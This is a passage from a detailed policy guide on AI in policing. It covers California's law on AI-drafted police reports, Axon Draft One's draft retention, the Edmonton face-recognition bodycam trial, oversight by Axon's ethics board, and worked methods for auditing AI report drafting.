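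- The report names every AI program used and includes the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer signs to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The department keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, it keeps an audit log that identifies the person who used the AI and any recordings the AI used.

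Summaries of the law differ on how much a department has to keep. A bulletin from the law firm LCW, *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, tells departments to keep all drafts and log who made edits. The statute requires neither. It requires departments to keep the "first draft", which it defines as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and the only facts it requires in the log are the two in the list.

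The bulletin may reflect an earlier version of the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced in February 2025, called for an audit log covering draft, interim and final reports. Following the bulletin would be legally safe for a department but difficult with Draft One, which doesn't save the versions an officer creates while editing.

The narrower duty to keep only the AI's original draft is still useful, because anyone who has both that draft and the signed report can compare them and see what the officer changed. The edits in between seldom matter. The comparison would miss a correction that the officer later reversed, but that is a small loss compared with having no draft.

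The law also states that a draft is not the officer's statement. This protects an officer who corrects the software's draft. Otherwise, a defense lawyer could present the correction as a change in her story, even though the software wrote the first version.

The law is weaker on enforcement. The section sets no penalty and assigns no one to check whether departments comply. EFF, which supported the bill, said it would monitor compliance itself. That will be hard for an outside group because California exempts police report narratives from public records requests. A resident would have to start with the settings, the policy and the logs, while people with access to the case would have to review the drafts.

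The law's definition of AI is also narrower than the list of functions in an Axon quote. It covers software that drafts report narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. A Brief One case summary doesn't appear to count, even if a prosecutor relies on it more than on the report. The law might also not cover an officer who types her notes into a general chatbot and asks for a narrative, since she used neither a recording nor dictation. A department's own policy should therefore apply the same rules to any AI-written report.

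The law lets vendors use the information they process only for the department's purposes or under a court order, but it also lets them access the data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". That wording could cover a lot of ordinary product development, so a California department that wants to keep its recordings out of Axon's development work still needs the contract terms and the opt-out email described earlier.

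### What Draft One keeps now

When California's law passed, EFF saw three possibilities: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using Draft One. Axon changed the product, announcing in its release notes for November and December 2025 that customers could now keep original drafts (Axon, 2025). It said the feature supports new legislation. The update was due to reach American police departments on December 11, two months after the bill became law and three weeks before the law took effect.

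The feature is available only to state and local police in the United States. The May 2026 guide still states that Axon "will release" it in December 2025. This is evidently leftover text, since the release notes list the feature as available and the guide explains how to use it.

Draft retention is off by default. Axon says it doesn't want to store drafts automatically before a department has updated its policies and retention schedules. That concern is reasonable, but a California department that leaves the setting off is breaking the law unless it saves the drafts some other way. Small departments are the most likely to miss this because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, they have very few IT professionals.

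Axon has also filled the gap Lafayette ran into. The guide describes a usage report that covers every officer in the department for any chosen dates and includes drafts made in Axon's own records system. The next table compares the records available before the law, the records it requires, and those Draft One can now provide.

| Record | Draft One in July 2025 | California's law | Draft One in May 2026 |
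|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Logged, officer by officer | Required | Logged, with a department-wide report |
| Which recordings the AI used | Logged | Required | Logged |
| Original draft | Not kept | Required | Kept if the department turns retention on |
| Officer's spoken or typed notes for the draft | Not logged | Not required | Not kept; the log shows only whether she added any |
| Versions during editing | Not kept | Not required | Not kept |

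Departments that use another company's records system still have to match drafts to reports, because the log in Axon Evidence identifies the recordings behind a draft but not the report that the officer pasted it into. The disclosure at the end of a report remains the simplest way to find AI-assisted reports in such a system.

California departments have to write their own disclosure footer. Axon's default footer repeats the default acknowledgment, which names Draft One but doesn't contain the sentence California requires. Officers can delete the footer before they submit the report. The log will still record that they used Draft One, but a defense lawyer reading the report won't know to ask for the log.

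### Tracing the false sentence

Suppose the officer's department had turned on draft retention. The defense lawyer asks who wrote that the driver had mentioned the pills. The department downloads the original draft, a plain text file marked as AI-generated. The sentence about the pills is the same in the draft and the signed report, but the street name is different. It seems the software generated the false statement and the officer overlooked it.

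That conclusion isn't certain, because Axon doesn't store the notes an officer can add before Draft One writes the report. If the officer had typed "driver knew about pills" in her notes, the original draft could contain the same sentence, and the mistake would be hers.

If the log shows that the officer added nothing, the sentence came from the software. If she did add something, the transcript is the next place to look. A transcript that attributes the remark to the driver would explain the error on its own. If the transcript has the right speaker, nobody can tell whether the drafting model or the officer made the mistake.

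A department can mostly avoid this problem by having officers add their own observations after they insert the draft, so that anything they add shows up as a difference between the original draft and the signed report. It can enforce this rule by turning off the setting that lets officers add details before drafting. This is less convenient for officers, because the draft will have more gaps and they have to write finished sentences themselves. That seems acceptable for short, simple reports, but it might remove most of the software's benefit for incidents where the officer saw much more than anyone said aloud.

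Comparing the AI's draft with the signed report also shows what an officer took out. The ACLU describes a training slideshow in which Vigilant, a license plate reader company, recommended that police leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Suppose an officer says on camera that a plate reader flagged the car, the draft mentions it, and she deletes the line. The original draft would still contain that line, and nobody could detect the deletion from the signed report alone.

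### When to delete a draft

A department that turns on draft retention also chooses whether Axon Evidence deletes an original draft when it deletes the recordings behind it. If the department keeps video of traffic stops for two years and reports for seven, this option deletes the drafts after two years. That is five years too early in California, where the law requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report. Axon advises departments to leave the option off if they have to keep reports longer than recordings. With the option off, the drafts stay in the system indefinitely.

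Axon's own records system follows different rules. It deletes the drafts when a department expunges a report, which makes sense because the report is gone too. But if staff redact a narrative while sealing part of a record, the system deletes the whole original draft, even though the rest of the report survives. Axon recommends downloading the draft first. A clerk who handles only a few such requests a year could easily forget, so the step belongs on the department's checklist for sealing records.

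California departments should also ask Axon which version it counts as the original. An officer can ask for a shorter or longer draft, add details to generate another version, or discard the draft and start again. Axon defines the original as the initial version that the officer reviews before inserting it, which could mean the first text she saw or the one she finally chose. California's definition points to the first. If the software keeps only the last version, a false sentence in the first could disappear from the record when the officer presses "Shorter". Axon could easily clear this up, and the safest answer would be that it keeps every version the AI generates.

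### Keeping drafts where no law requires it

Departments in other states can leave draft retention off. Some prosecutors may prefer that, because each draft is one more document to review and perhaps hand over. Storage isn't a serious objection to keeping drafts, since ten thousand drafts of 400 words take up about 24 megabytes, roughly as much as a minute or two of body camera video.

The stronger objection to keeping the AI's drafts is that defense lawyers will use them against officers. A lawyer may ask the jury why an officer's report changed eight times, even if she did her job well by correcting eight mistakes. A department outside California can copy that state's rule into its own policy and say that an AI draft isn't the officer's statement, but a court doesn't have to agree.

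Keeping the draft can also protect officers. In the example, without the original draft, the officer who signed the report has only her word that she didn't invent the driver's admission, and an accusation of lying can end a police career. With the draft, she can probably show that she missed the software's mistake, a much less serious failure. A department that is unsure should turn retention on from the first day, because it can't recreate a draft it never saved. Running the software again on the same recording may produce different text, especially if Axon has changed the model.

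## Deciding on functions added after purchase

The settings a department chooses cover only the functions that exist when it chooses them. Body cameras upload their recordings to the vendor's cloud, so the vendor can add functions there without replacing the cameras. Vendors also update the cameras themselves, as Axon plans to do with the Body 5 Pro.

A function that identifies people changes what the camera is for. Suppose a woman walks past the traffic stop in the earlier example. The camera records her, but the police have no reason to look at her and don't learn who she is. With face recognition, software measures the face of everyone who comes close enough, including hers, and compares it with the faces on a list. A council that approved cameras to document officers' encounters with the public has not considered this use.

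Axon publicly gave up face recognition on its cameras in 2019, then began testing it with the police in Edmonton, Alberta, in 2025.

### The ethics board's advice in 2019

Axon set up an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018, with outside experts in fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties. The board's job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

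The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It told Axon not to deploy the technology until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even if the technology met those conditions, the board would return to the question of whether such use could ever be ethical. It also wanted to see evidence of a real benefit before anyone discussed a product, and it wanted every place that adopted one to decide openly and democratically. It refused to endorse any system that customers could adapt to whatever purpose they liked.

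The board avoided the word "accuracy" because it covers two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the software matches a stranger to someone on the list, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone who is on it. Reducing one generally increases the other. For a list of wanted people, the board worried more about false positives, because an alert could prepare an officer for a confrontation with an innocent person.

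Even a low false positive rate produces many false matches when the software scans many people. Suppose cameras scan 5,000 faces in a day and 35 belong to people on the list. If the software finds 90% of those 35 and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else, it will produce about 32 correct matches and 50 false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 5 false matches. A vendor could call either version "99% accurate", but most alerts from the first version would be wrong.

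Axon accepted the board's main recommendation. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that current face matching technology "raises serious ethical concerns". *Axon AI Ethics Board*, an account by the Policing Project, the New York University center that staffed the board, reports that Axon agreed not to develop face matching products "given the current state of the technology". The promise therefore depended on the technology staying poor, and Axon could decide when it had improved.

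The board supported Axon's continued research on detecting faces and following them through a video, because this helps staff blur people before releasing footage. But the board noted that Axon could later adapt what it learned to other uses.

### The resignations in 2022

The board had expected to take up face recognition again once the technology improved, but most of its members left before that happened. In 2022, eight members, including Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the board, resigned in protest over a Taser-equipped drone, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) counts nine resignations and reports that Axon put the drone project on hold.

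Axon now consults its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council instead. Smith (2025) announced the Edmonton trial in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* and wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from the council. He did not report what the council had advised or whether any member had objected.

### The Edmonton trial

On December 3, 2025, up to 50 Edmonton officers began using cameras with face recognition on their normal shifts, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial "early-stage field research" and "not a launch". Although Axon had not launched a product, its system had compared real people's faces with a police watch list, so any claim from 2026 that the company has stayed out of face recognition is wrong.

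Edmonton's main list had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged in categories such as "armed and dangerous", "escape risk" and "high-risk offender". A second list had 724 people with at least one warrant for a serious crime. The ethics board had discussed a similar use in 2019, but for a "small subset" of people on a most-wanted list. About nine in ten of Edmonton's entries came from the main list of flags and cautions. Smith's principles also let each agency choose its own list, which is close to the kind of customization the board refused to endorse.

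The trial had some good safeguards. The software ran only in daylight and only while an officer was actively recording. In what the police called "Silent Mode", officers received no alerts, so they could not stop anyone because of a false match. Specially trained officers checked the possible matches later. The police said they would delete the still images after the test but keep the original video under their usual rules.

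In silent mode, the trial can test the matching but not how officers react to alerts, so it can't establish that alerts make officers safer. Testing only in daylight leaves out night shifts, when officers may have the most trouble recognizing someone. Checking the matches reveals only false positives. To count the people the software missed, the police would have to compare its results with the names of people on the list whom officers are known to have met.

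### Reasons for and against the trial

Kurt Martin, the acting superintendent in charge, said that the technology could eventually warn officers of a dangerous person nearby so they could call for help. To justify resuming work on it, Smith wrote that the software had become much more accurate, that rules for its use were clearer, and that police wanted it. He also cited a survey in which 78% of American adults believed face recognition could help find missing people, but people who believe that may still not want every patrol officer's camera to scan faces. Smith's best argument is that police already use the technology, so someone should find out how to limit its errors. British police have made 1,300 arrests with live face recognition in two years, according to the Associated Press, though that figure doesn't include how many people they scanned or wrongly stopped.

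Friedman told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea," but he said this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and show a clear benefit, and he wanted local legislators to debate the technology before the police used it. He thought neither the police nor a vendor should make the decision alone.

Axon's own statement partly supports him. The company acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle "can disproportionately impact accuracy for darker-skinned individuals". In 2019 the board made equal performance across races one of its conditions, which Axon had not shown it had met. A silent trial is a reasonable way to collect evidence on equal performance, but only if Axon and the police publish error rates for different groups. That matters in Edmonton, where Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta, described the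 police's relationship with Black and Indigenous residents as sometimes "frosty".

Axon also declined to name the company that supplied the face recognition model. CBC News later obtained documents and emails showing that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli firm, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that Essex Police in England had temporarily stopped using Corsight's software after an assessment identified possible demographic bias. Corsight had also received a quality mark from the British Standards Institution after an independent assessment. Edmonton's residents could not weigh either fact during the planned month of testing because they didn't know which company's software was scanning them.

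### The privacy commissioner's role

Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy impact assessment on December 2, the day before the trial began. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes an Edmonton Journal report that the assessment arrived that afternoon.

McLeod and the police disagreed about what the law required. She said a pilot needs the same privacy assessment as any other project and that "there is no exception in the act for pilots", according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police answered that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her permission.

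The police may well be right that they didn't need the commissioner's permission. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, Alberta's public bodies must send some assessments to the commissioner for "review and comment", which is weaker than approval. But a review can't be done in time to improve a trial that starts the next morning. The City of Edmonton's *Privacy Impact Assessment Administrative Standard* requires city departments to send an assessment to the commissioner before they implement innovative technology. The police would have met that rule with less than a day to spare, so a useful rule has to set a minimum period for the review.

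The police had also given residents reason to expect something different. In Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*, a page about an older tool that compares suspects' photos with mugshots, the police promised not to use the tool for surveillance or on live streams. The camera trial used another company's software, so it didn't literally break that promise, but few residents would have made that distinction. A copy of Edmonton Police Service's *Body Worn Video Cameras* from August 2026 still said the cameras had no built-in face recognition. This may be technically true, since Malwarebytes reported that the matching happened in a cloud service, but a person being filmed has no reason to care where it happens.

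The Edmonton Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the police, had heard about the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said it had no objections because the trial would only collect data for further assessment. The commission's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January 22 record no discussion of the trial. Neither do its approved minutes for April 16, although news organizations had reported on the CBC documents that week. Members may have discussed the trial in the closed part of either meeting, but the public could not have followed that discussion.

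### Results and present status

The police have not published the trial's error rates, as far as public records show. Biometric Update, relying on CBC's reporting, described a "critical fault" that stopped the matching for a week. The police asked for a three-week extension into January, but it was unclear whether they got it. A week-long outage in a one-month trial is a significant result, since an officer who relied on alerts would have had none during it.

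In April 2026, McLeod was still reviewing the project, and Henderson said that the police would report on the trial before any further action. The police and the commission had planned to use the results to decide on more testing in 2026. No decision appears to be public. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputes. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada.

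### What a vendor's board can do

Axon's original board had much better information than most city councils. Axon promised to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how it would prevent misuse. Members asked engineers detailed questions and reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused to answer. They could also influence a product before Axon had spent much money on it.

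In return, members signed nondisclosure agreements that barred them from discussing a product until Axon made it public. They therefore couldn't discuss it during development, when the board was most useful to Axon. The board also had too little time to examine every product or update, so a department can't assume that an ethics board has looked at a function listed in the latest release notes.

The board's membership seems to have been a bigger problem than the money its members received. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year and offered another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and members still resigned over the drone. But Axon chose the first members, and most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited declined. In a 2018 open letter, a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP had called real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical under any safeguards.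 The board therefore lacked some of the people most likely to tell Axon never to build it.

The board also could not block a product. When Axon agreed with it in 2019, the company's decision helped keep face recognition off the cameras of thousands of departments for six years, which no single city council could have done. When members disagreed strongly in 2022, they could make the dispute public only by resigning. Their resignations appear to have helped stop the drone, but members could resign only once, and they were no longer on the board when Axon returned to face recognition.

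A department should treat advice from a vendor's board as evidence. It can ask Axon for its advisory council's written advice on a function, including any dissent, and for the tests the council saw. If Axon won't provide them, its statement that it consulted the council should count for very little.

### A procedure for new functions

The following procedure would work for a body camera, an evidence platform or both.

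1. **List the approved functions.** Starting from the inventory made before the purchase, the department publishes each function's purpose, the data it uses, who sees the results, whether it works on old recordings, and who approved it. Ottawa's police have a useful entry of this kind. Their risk register for new Axon cameras states, "No facial recognition or biometric identification used", according to Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026). That sentence doesn't ban face recognition, but it would make a later change easy to spot.

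2. **Keep everything else off.** A named official compares the vendor's release notes and the settings page with the list after every update. If the contract provides no off switch, the official removes officers' permission to use the function. If the function runs anyway, the department forbids officers to use its results and tells the council.

3. **Ask three questions.** Does the function identify people? Does it infer something about their conduct? Does it act in real time, while an officer is still dealing with someone? If all the answers are no, the official can approve it after a short test. A yes to any of them requires a fresh review, even if the vendor calls the function a free trial or nobody sees its output yet.

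4. **Review the function before using it.** The department describes one specific use, then its benefits, its costs and the design changes that would reduce the costs. These steps come from the Axon board's own framework. For alerts like those planned in Edmonton, the first figure to find is how often someone hurt an officer who hadn't seen a warning already in the police database. If that almost never happens, even an accurate system would have little benefit. The privacy reviewer should get at least 60 days, and the elected or civilian body that approved the cameras should decide in public, at an ordinance hearing if the city has one.

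5. **Set an end date.** The approval limits the number of officers, the people who may be on any watch list, and the acceptable rate of each kind of error. The function switches off on that date unless the same body renews it after reading the published results.

The table applies the three questions to functions that Axon has announced or tested. The decisions in the last column are recommendations.

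| Function | Identifies people? | Infers conduct? | Acts in real time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a poor transcript | No | No | No | Approve and add to the list |
| AI Auto-Tagging | No | No | No | Approve after testing for wrong categories |
| Attribute Search | It can single someone out by clothing | No | No | Fresh review |
| Live translation | No | No | Yes | Fresh review, mainly of translation errors |
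| Escalation Detection | No | Yes | Yes | Fresh review |
| Face recognition in silent mode | Yes | No | No alerts to officers | Fresh review |
| Face recognition with alerts | Yes | No | Yes | Another review, using results from silent mode |

The last two rows need separate approvals because a false match in silent mode gives a reviewer a wrong result to discard, while a false alert on the street may lead an officer to draw a weapon. Smith's principles also call for stricter standards as the technology gets closer to real-time use.

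A department will feel the most pressure to skip the review after a shocking crime, when a vendor can offer to switch on a function the same day. The Axon board warned that critical events can widen a technology's use beyond its original purpose. When a child is missing, investigators can still search the relevant footage themselves or with functions already on the list. An untested identification function would give them matches with an unknown error rate when they have the least time to follow false leads.

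## Auditing the system in use

After a department approves an AI function, it still has to find out how officers use it and how often it makes mistakes. Many people have the authority to check. Since the start of 2025, auditors in at least seven American cities have published reviews of police cameras, databases or surveillance tools. Almost none of them tested AI, although many of their methods would work for it.

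### Who can audit

Recordings, drafts and logs sit on the vendor's servers, but auditors rarely deal with the vendor. They usually ask the police department, which exports the data or gives them a login. Local law varies, but these arrangements are typical:

| Auditor | Authority | Access to data the vendor holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police audit unit | Department policy | Whatever the department can see | It reports to the chief |
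| City auditor | City charter or council | Exports or a login from the police | It has every other city department to audit too |
| Inspector general | Charter or ordinance, sometimes with subpoenas | The same, with a stronger right to demand it | The police can usually reject its recommendations |
| Court-appointed monitor | Court order | Whatever the order covers | The access ends with the case |
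| Auditor under contract | Contract with the city | The case files the contract covers | It may be unable to follow a problem into other cases |
| Outside researcher | Agreement with the department or vendor | Whatever they agree to share | Either can refuse |

A login is better than an export because the auditor doesn't have to trust somebody else's selection. According to Axon's guide to Draft One, she needs permission to generate reports and user audit trails, and a separate permission to play recordings. Axon also logs each download of an original draft, so the department can see which cases she picked. She can keep her selection private by downloading every draft from the period.

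New York City's charter has a rule that other cities could copy at little cost. It requires the police inspector general to publish how often the police refused a request for information. In the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026), the inspector general's office reported that the police had given it everything it requested for its open investigations. But the office had only an acting head. *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (Sussman, 2026) reports that the Department of Investigation, the office's parent agency, said it was waiting for a new commissioner to fill the job. It also reports that a spokesperson for the mayor said the mayor's promises of more oversight had never included the office.

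A court-appointed monitor may have the strongest access, but only while court supervision lasts. A federal court ended its supervision of Seattle's police in September 2025, after 13 years, and the city's inspector general took over the monitor's duties, according to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A monitor who judges stops or use of force partly from police reports needs to know which reports AI drafted, because errors in a draft could carry over into the monitor's findings.

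Outside researchers depend on goodwill to audit these systems. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* describes how Truleo's platform works and assesses its safeguards, but still calls for independent testing of the platform's claimed benefits.

### License plate readers in Los Angeles

The most instructive review for auditing a vendor's system is *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), which the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General published in July. It covers alerts from license plate readers in August and September 2025. Cameras in about 1,500 patrol cars compare passing plates with lists of wanted vehicles and alert the officers inside. An officer can confirm that the camera read the plate correctly and then choose an outcome from a menu in Axon's application.

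The police extracted two months of these alerts, about 50,000, and gave them to the inspector general. His staff removed duplicates, which left 5,911 different plates. For stops that ended in an arrest, they also watched body camera video and read the reports.

| What the inspector general counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Plates read by the department's cameras | 210,568,103 |
| Different plates that set off alerts in Axon's application | 5,911 |
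| Alerts recorded as "no action taken" | 4,575 |
| Alerts where the recorded action didn't match what happened | 1,182 |
| Correct plate matches where the vehicle turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 |

The largest category, "no action taken", means very little because the application records it whenever an officer chooses nothing. The menu also allows only one choice, and officers in different cars at the same scene can record different outcomes. The counts of 4,575, 1,182 and 161 already add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates, so the categories must overlap. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

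The 161 cases in the review were alerts, not stops, and they came through Axon's application. Senator Hawley has since cited them as mistaken stops, in a passage about police departments leaving Flock. The inspector general suggested that some vehicles stay on the lists after their owners get them back, a problem that changing vendors wouldn't fix. A driver whose recovered car is still on a list could face a high-risk stop, in which officers generally draw their weapons and order people out of the car. Officers used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests.

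The review doesn't report how often the cameras misread a plate, even though officers can mark an alert as incorrect. It therefore covers police use of the software's output much better than the software itself.

It also shows how weak internal checks can be. Department policy requires periodic audits of who uses the plate data, but the police Audit Division had issued only one, in 2022. That audit found inactive accounts that nobody had closed, and an administrator now closes them every weekday. The department's technology bureau checks search terms every month but keeps no formal record of the results. Officers type case details into free-text boxes, which makes misuse harder to find. When the inspector general asked the bureau to look for searches related to immigration enforcement, it checked terms including "immigration" and "ICE" and found none, but this check would have missed a search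 where the officer typed only "investigation".

Nobody could establish how much of Axon's plate data Flock could see. The police department searched that data through Flock's application but had no written agreement with either company on protecting it there. In 2020, California's state auditor had told the department to strengthen its contracts with plate reader vendors. Its contract with Motorola, the third vendor, does allow it to audit the company's privacy and security program once a year. A similar clause allowing police to audit accuracy would be useful in contracts for report-drafting software.

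The inspector general recommended annual audits and a standard way to record stops that begin with an alert. He also recommended a pause on new cameras and contracts until the public had a say and the department had reassessed its vendors. Two months later, the police commission approved the ten-year Axon contract and the streetlight pilot.

### What other auditors examined

Seattle comes closest to having a permanent program. Each year the Seattle Office of Inspector General reviews how the police use surveillance technology, how they share and protect the data, what the technology costs, how it may affect civil liberties, and the results of internal audits and complaints. The reviews have no separate heading for accuracy, although a reviewer could raise it under civil liberties. The reviews published in 2025 covered 11 technologies, including plate readers, tracking devices and tools that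 extract data from phones. None of these technologies writes draft reports, transcribes recordings or scores officers.

Those reviews also covered use in 2024. Seattle's council approved Fusus in late 2024 and the police used it in 2025, so the first review wasn't due until 2026. If software changes every quarter, reviews on that schedule will often describe a version officers no longer use.

New York's annual audits under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act mostly examine documents. The act requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and the inspector general checks those policies. Jocelyn Strauber, then the city's investigation commissioner, testified that auditing every technology each year wasn't feasible, so each report concentrates on the ones that most concern the public (citymeetings.nyc's *DOI's approach to annual POST Act audits*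 (2025)). The 2023 audit covered five technologies, including a robot dog and a GPS tracker, and found that the police had amended old policies instead of writing new ones. The next audit looked more at how the police used drones, and found that they had expanded that use without following their own rules on supervision, amNewYork reported.

The police rejected several recommendations in the inspector general's first POST Act report, published in 2022. In 2025 the city council amended the act, and in February 2026 the police rewrote their policies. The New York City Department of Investigation now counts three of the rejected recommendations as fully implemented and three more as partly implemented. A council can therefore still write an auditor's recommendations into law after the police reject them.

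Audits of body cameras usually check whether officers switch them on. Among the most thorough is the Atlanta City Auditor's Office's *Atlanta Police Department Body-Worn Cameras Follow-Up* (2025), which compared 740,194 dispatched calls with the recordings and found video for 88%, up from 33% in the office's 2018 audit. In a sample of videos, officers had started and stopped the camera properly 79% of the time. For 11 of the 16 earlier recommendations, the police had either carried them out or reduced the risks behind them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta police are better at using body cameras but not always* (2025) reports that the police chief, Darin Schierbaum, praised the cameras after the audit for supporting officers and exposing misconduct.

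Auditors in Atlanta found that more than 30% of the forms on which supervisors record their video reviews were missing. If supervisors skip a review that policy already requires, a department shouldn't count on them to catch false sentences in AI-drafted reports. The auditors also advised the police to get a way to track the forms in Axon's platform "if feasible". A department's ability to supervise its sergeants therefore depends partly on what Axon's product can do.

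Other audits have been narrower. In Philadelphia, *The Citizens Police Oversight Commission audit examines body-worn camera compliance* (2025) covers a random sample of 75 reports on vehicle stops in one district, with 119 videos. Nine of the 73 incidents that should have had footage had none. New York City's Comptroller, its chief financial officer, found in *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) that the police took more than a year to produce requested footage in 20% of cases. Minnesota requires audits of body cameras and plate readers every two years, and Minneapolis sends its *Police Body Worn Camera Audit Report* (2025) to a commission of the state legislature. A legislature could add AI-drafted reports to such a law without creating a new auditor.

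Only one published outside audit, from Las Cruces, New Mexico, appears to comment on AI-drafted police reports. The city's police adopted Draft One in 2025, and the city pays OIR Group, a California firm, to review closed internal investigations twice a year. The review presented in March 2026 covered 12 investigations. In one, someone had challenged parts of a report as inaccurate, and the officer admitted that "he could not recall which sections were ...", according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports*. In another, the auditors noticed that different officers' reports shared much of their phrasing, and warned that this could weaken the reports as evidence.

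The firm urged supervisors to review the reports carefully. The police chief, Jeremy Story, answered that supervisors had always needed to do that, that the department had trained them and its officers, and that the software was a "meaningful time-saver". He is right that supervisors have always needed to review reports carefully, but without the original draft, neither they nor the officer can tell which sentences came from the software.

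The Las Cruces findings came from two cases that reached the auditors for other reasons, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. No city auditor or inspector general appears to have published a test of AI transcription, report drafting or footage review against a department's own recordings. Auditors may lack the technical skills, and some of the software is very new. Auditors also tend to check compliance with written rules, and few police policies set a maximum error rate.

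Hospitals use similar software. In a 2026 review, the Office of Inspector General at the federal Department of Veterans Affairs examined AI tools, including one that writes notes on medical visits. The department had classified that tool as high-impact, which requires testing before use and human oversight, but it had no AI-specific way to report safety events caused by AI-written documents. Police departments could set up a channel for prosecutors, defense lawyers and officers to report errors in drafts, and an auditor could start with those reports.

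### A worked audit of report drafting

Suppose about 170 officers in a department filed 6,000 reports with Draft One in six months. The auditor first downloads the original drafts and the department-wide usage report. She also checks the log of settings changes before she draws a sample, because if someone turned draft retention off in March, the drafts from March will be missing.

Next she matches each draft to a signed report. If another company makes the records management system, she does this using names, dates and the disclosure. She should publish the number of drafts she can't match. Officers will have discarded some of them, but others may belong to reports from which an officer deleted the disclosure.

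She then numbers the matched reports and has a computer pick 300 at random. Neither she nor the department should choose them, because people tend to pick interesting cases.

For each report, the reviewer plays the recording and notes who said and did what before she reads the original draft, and then the signed report. If she first reads "The driver stated that he knew about the pills," she may well think she hears the driver say it when she plays the recording. Mustafa and Husain had people correct lists of events that AI had generated from police video, and they warn that this method can anchor people to the list and lead them to miss events that the AI left out.

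The reviewer counts the same kinds of serious error as in a pilot. She also notes whether the sound was noisy or several people talked at once, so that a good average doesn't hide failures on difficult recordings. Imagine that the 300 reports come out like this:

| | Signed report has no serious error | Signed report has a serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft has no serious error | 261 | 3 | 264 |
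| Original draft has a serious error | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Total | 288 | 12 | 300 |

An auditor with only the signed reports would find an error rate of 4%. With the drafts, she could also see that the software made a serious error in 36 of them (12%) and that officers corrected 27 of those drafts (75%). The false statement about the pills would be among the nine errors they missed. In the other three bad reports, the officer introduced the error, so better software wouldn't have prevented it.

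With 95% confidence, the error rate in signed reports is between about 2% and 7%, and the share of bad drafts that officers fix is between about 59% and 86%. The auditor also needs a sample of reports written without AI. If 5% of those contain a serious error, the department has no reason to think Draft One has made its reports worse.

She measures edits by using a computer to compare the words in each of the 6,000 signed reports with those in its draft. She should leave out the disclosure, because Axon adds it after saving the original draft, and count filled gaps separately. A low rate of editing may mean a careless officer or a good draft, so she can use it only to choose which reports to read next. She could also use these files to measure the shared phrasing that bothered the auditors in Las Cruces. She should compare it with the shared phrasing in reports from before the purchase, since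 many officers already used templates.

The auditor searches separately for changed incident types. She exports the log of draft requests as a spreadsheet and looks for officers who made two requests for the same recording but described the incident differently, especially where the first description would have triggered a block. She reads all of those reports, not a sample, because there should be few and some will be honest corrections. She also compares what officers entered with the final charges in the records system. She should also review any report entered as "no arrest" in a case that led to a felony charge, even if the entry was true when the officer made it.

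The sample is too small to rank officers. It includes fewer than two reports per officer, so one mistake could give a careful officer an error rate of 50% or 100%. To check individual officers, the auditor can use the computer comparison to find those with unusual patterns, then read 20 or 30 reports by each. Types of case are easier to check. If domestic disputes matter most, she can draw an extra random sample of those and report the result separately.

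### When the auditor finds no errors

A clean result also needs arithmetic. Suppose none of the 300 reports contains a serious error. The true rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed the bad reports. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 good reports in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is

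p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide 3 by the number of reports. Smaller samples support much weaker statements:

| Reports checked, with no serious error | The true rate is below about | Bad reports that could remain among 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 570 |
| 75 | 3.9% | 235 |
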